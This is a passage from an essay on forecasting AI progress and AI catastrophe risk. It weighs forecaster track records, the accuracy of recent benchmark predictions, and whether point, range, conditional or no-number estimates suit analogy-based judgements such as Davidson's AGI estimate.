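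The study gives little support to precise figures for AI catastrophe. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say they cannot draw conclusions from their data about forecasts that look several years ahead. Three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points. The evidence suggests that people can usefully distinguish 65 per cent from 80, but does not show that they can distinguish 0.4 per cent from 3.

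### Is a track record a local fact?

Norton's theory allows for probabilities that the forecaster cannot explain. Suppose that about 70 per cent of the events that a forecaster gave a 70 per cent probability have happened. This fact about the forecaster and those questions licenses trust in the next 70 per cent forecast if the new question is like the old ones. Similarly, results for many pairs of coins licensed a prediction about a new pair if it came from the same mint.

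Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can reveal whether someone overestimates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability, and the second does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. For the first to have a 95 per cent chance of the better score, each would have to answer about a trillion questions under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

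These figures assume that the two people forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the one question in a hundred with a true probability below 1 per cent, and somewhat more than a hundred thousand questions are enough under the logarithmic score. A test using only such rare events would need one or two thousand questions. A simpler check is to count how many of the events happen. If someone gives each of 300 independent events a probability of 1 per cent and the forecasts are right, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that none of the events happens.

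Overestimates of rare events are therefore detectable in principle, but it is harder to find hundreds of rare events that resemble human extinction and whose outcomes are already known. A forecaster's record on rare floods or coups would be good evidence about their AI forecasts only if skill carries over from one subject to the other, so trust in the forecaster would also rest on an analogy.

### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

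There is now direct evidence about whether that skill carries over. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

Todd, a writer on AI who is more bullish than most, also underestimated its progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He predicted 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53 per cent a year early. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve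 an open problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Other evaluations are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey were mostly close. They were almost exact on FrontierMath, at 40 per cent against an actual 40.7, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. *AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75.

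The errors are also less independent than they look. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and that he often set his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. Misjudging that trend would have made a person's forecasts too low on most tests, so ten missed benchmarks may mostly reflect one mistake. By the end of 2025 he had corrected this mistake, and his later forecasts were more accurate. People can learn from short-range questions with clear answers because they get the answers in time to use them.

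Even so, the results show that a good track record in one field may not carry over to another. The superforecasters earned their reputation in geopolitics and did worse than the experts on AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI progress an anomaly, where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail, though he reports that some specialists deny there is a problem. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. A single miss of this kind would prove little, since one in twenty events forecast at 5 per cent should happen, but it fits a pattern of low forecasts.

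A good record of forecasting AI capabilities may not carry over to other questions about AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the world in 2026. The technical predictions mostly came true, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of the political and cultural ones did not, such as a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. Nardo expects politics to matter more from now on, and nobody can predict a government's reaction by extrapolating a trend.

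Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that forecasts of AI milestones are worthwhile, because a record on past milestones is evidence about future ones. They also advised anyone who gave any weight to the extinction forecasts to prefer those of the superforecasters, whose median was about an eighth of the experts'. Todd's results weaken the case for that preference, because the superforecasters judged AI progress less accurately than the experts did.

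But the results do not show that the experts' 3 per cent is nearer the truth. An extinction forecast depends on how capable AI becomes and on what happens as a result, and no benchmark tests the second. A forecaster can underestimate progress in mathematics and still overestimate the danger. Sempere (2023) had already warned, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

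### Three tests of one estimate

Davidson's estimate of an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 is a good one to examine because he published the steps that led to it.

The weight of the analogy currently rests on his judgement that an ambitious research field has a 25 per cent chance of success within a century, which he uses to set his central first-trial chance. With calendar years as trials, that judgement gives a 4.2 per cent probability of AGI by 2036, while 15 per cent would give 2.5 per cent and 40 per cent would give 7 per cent. His list of 11 past successes cannot show which judgement is right because it contains no failures. A survey that also counted the failures could. If it found that 10 out of 40 comparable fields had succeeded within a century, the 25 per cent would rest on a fact about research fields, though somebody would still have to judge that AGI belongs among them.

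Davidson's estimate of 8 per cent changes under other defensible comparisons. His own combinations of choices gave probabilities from 1 to 18 per cent. Cotra's forecast, which started from the human brain and shared little with his method, gave 15 per cent by 2036, within that range. In 2021, then, the comparisons all gave a probability between about one in a hundred and one in five. That range is informative, though it is far less precise than 8 per cent and depends on which comparisons people thought of.

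Observation of AI systems could now largely replace the analogy for estimating the date of AGI. Suppose that nobody builds AGI in 2026, and that the evidence from AI systems is ten times as probable if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it is not. Someone who started from a first-trial chance of 1/100 then reaches a 37 per cent probability of AGI by 2036, while someone who started from 1/1,000 reaches 9 per cent, so the choice of analogy still matters greatly. If the evidence is a thousand times as probable, they reach 98 and 90 per cent and would make nearly the same plans. No one has measured this ratio, but the evidence is probably strong, since Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

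Alexander suggests in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that someone who understood AI well enough could tell whether AGI is within easy reach. If he is right, most of the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and very little from chance. Comparisons with other projects substitute for that knowledge, which researchers can now look for in the systems themselves. Studying the systems is much like tossing coin A after having only the record of coin B.

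The probability of a catastrophe does less well on the third test. People can observe how present systems behave, but the danger comes mainly from more capable systems that nobody has built. Present systems are a better source for the analogy than mammoths, because people build present and future systems with related methods. But the argument still rests on an analogy, so it needs a fact that connects the behaviour of present systems with that of their successors.

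### A point, a range, a condition or no number

A single figure such as 8 per cent is easy to compare with others and to score once the forecast date has passed. It is also easy to misread. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, presented a 15 per cent probability of doom as optimistic, which bewildered experts.

A range such as 1 to 18 per cent shows how much the estimate depends on the comparison, and it is often enough for a decision. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would prevent one in ten catastrophes, each costing 1,000 units. The measure is worth adopting if the probability of a catastrophe is above 1 per cent. Someone whose range is 2 to 10 per cent should adopt it and doesn't need a more exact figure. The two medians from the 2022 tournament, 0.38 and 3 per cent, fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so the disagreement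 between them would affect the decision.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* holds that urgent research and precautions are justified if there is even a 1 per cent chance that, within a decade, we will develop a technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. This argument needs only a threshold, so people with very different estimates can accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor object to arguments of this type because, with billions of lives at stake, even a 1 per cent risk could seem to justify stopping AI development altogether. Their objection is much stronger against drastic measures than against research, which costs little and might show that the 1 per cent estimate was wrong.

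A conditional probability makes one of the assumptions explicit. In its automated forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI models how their estimates would change if AI improves faster than they predict. Each model assumed a score on an index of AI capabilities that it gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded by March 2027. Under that assumption, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the headline figure from 0.47 to about 0.67 per cent.

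The most informative condition to attach to an estimate that rests on an analogy is that the analogy holds. For the two coins, that means reporting 0.83 if they share a bias and 0.50 if they do not, and letting readers supply their own probability that they do. Davidson's result has the same form. If fields like AI research have a 25 per cent chance of success in a century, the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 4 per cent.

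Conditional forecasts can still mislead people about what a policy would achieve. Alexander points out that a forecast of the economy "if the Democrats win" partly reflects the conditions that would make them win. The same problem arises with restrictions on AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance of alarming incidents. If they occur, governments have an 80 per cent chance of restricting AI, which would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 6 per cent. If they don't, governments have a 10 per cent chance of restricting AI, which would cut the risk from 2 to 1 per cent. Restrictions reduce the risk in both cases. Yet the probability of catastrophe is 4.3 per cent given restrictions and 2.4 per cent without them, because governments mostly impose them when the danger is already high.

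Narayanan and Kapoor want governments not to base policy on probabilities of extinction, but they do not ask forecasters to stop publishing them. They see no need for numbers when the aim is only to signal that experts are worried, and they praise the Center for AI Safety's short statement on AI risk for being blunt, although they disagree with it. Giving no number is the honest choice when neither facts nor a relevant track record support even a range, and this seems to be true of the comparison between humanity's future and the fate of the mammoths. Such an analogy can still show that a hypothesis deserves investigation, as Priestley's did for electricity. But people who write "a serious risk" and have 12 per cent in mind should give the number, or their readers may misjudge the odds, as Kennedy did.
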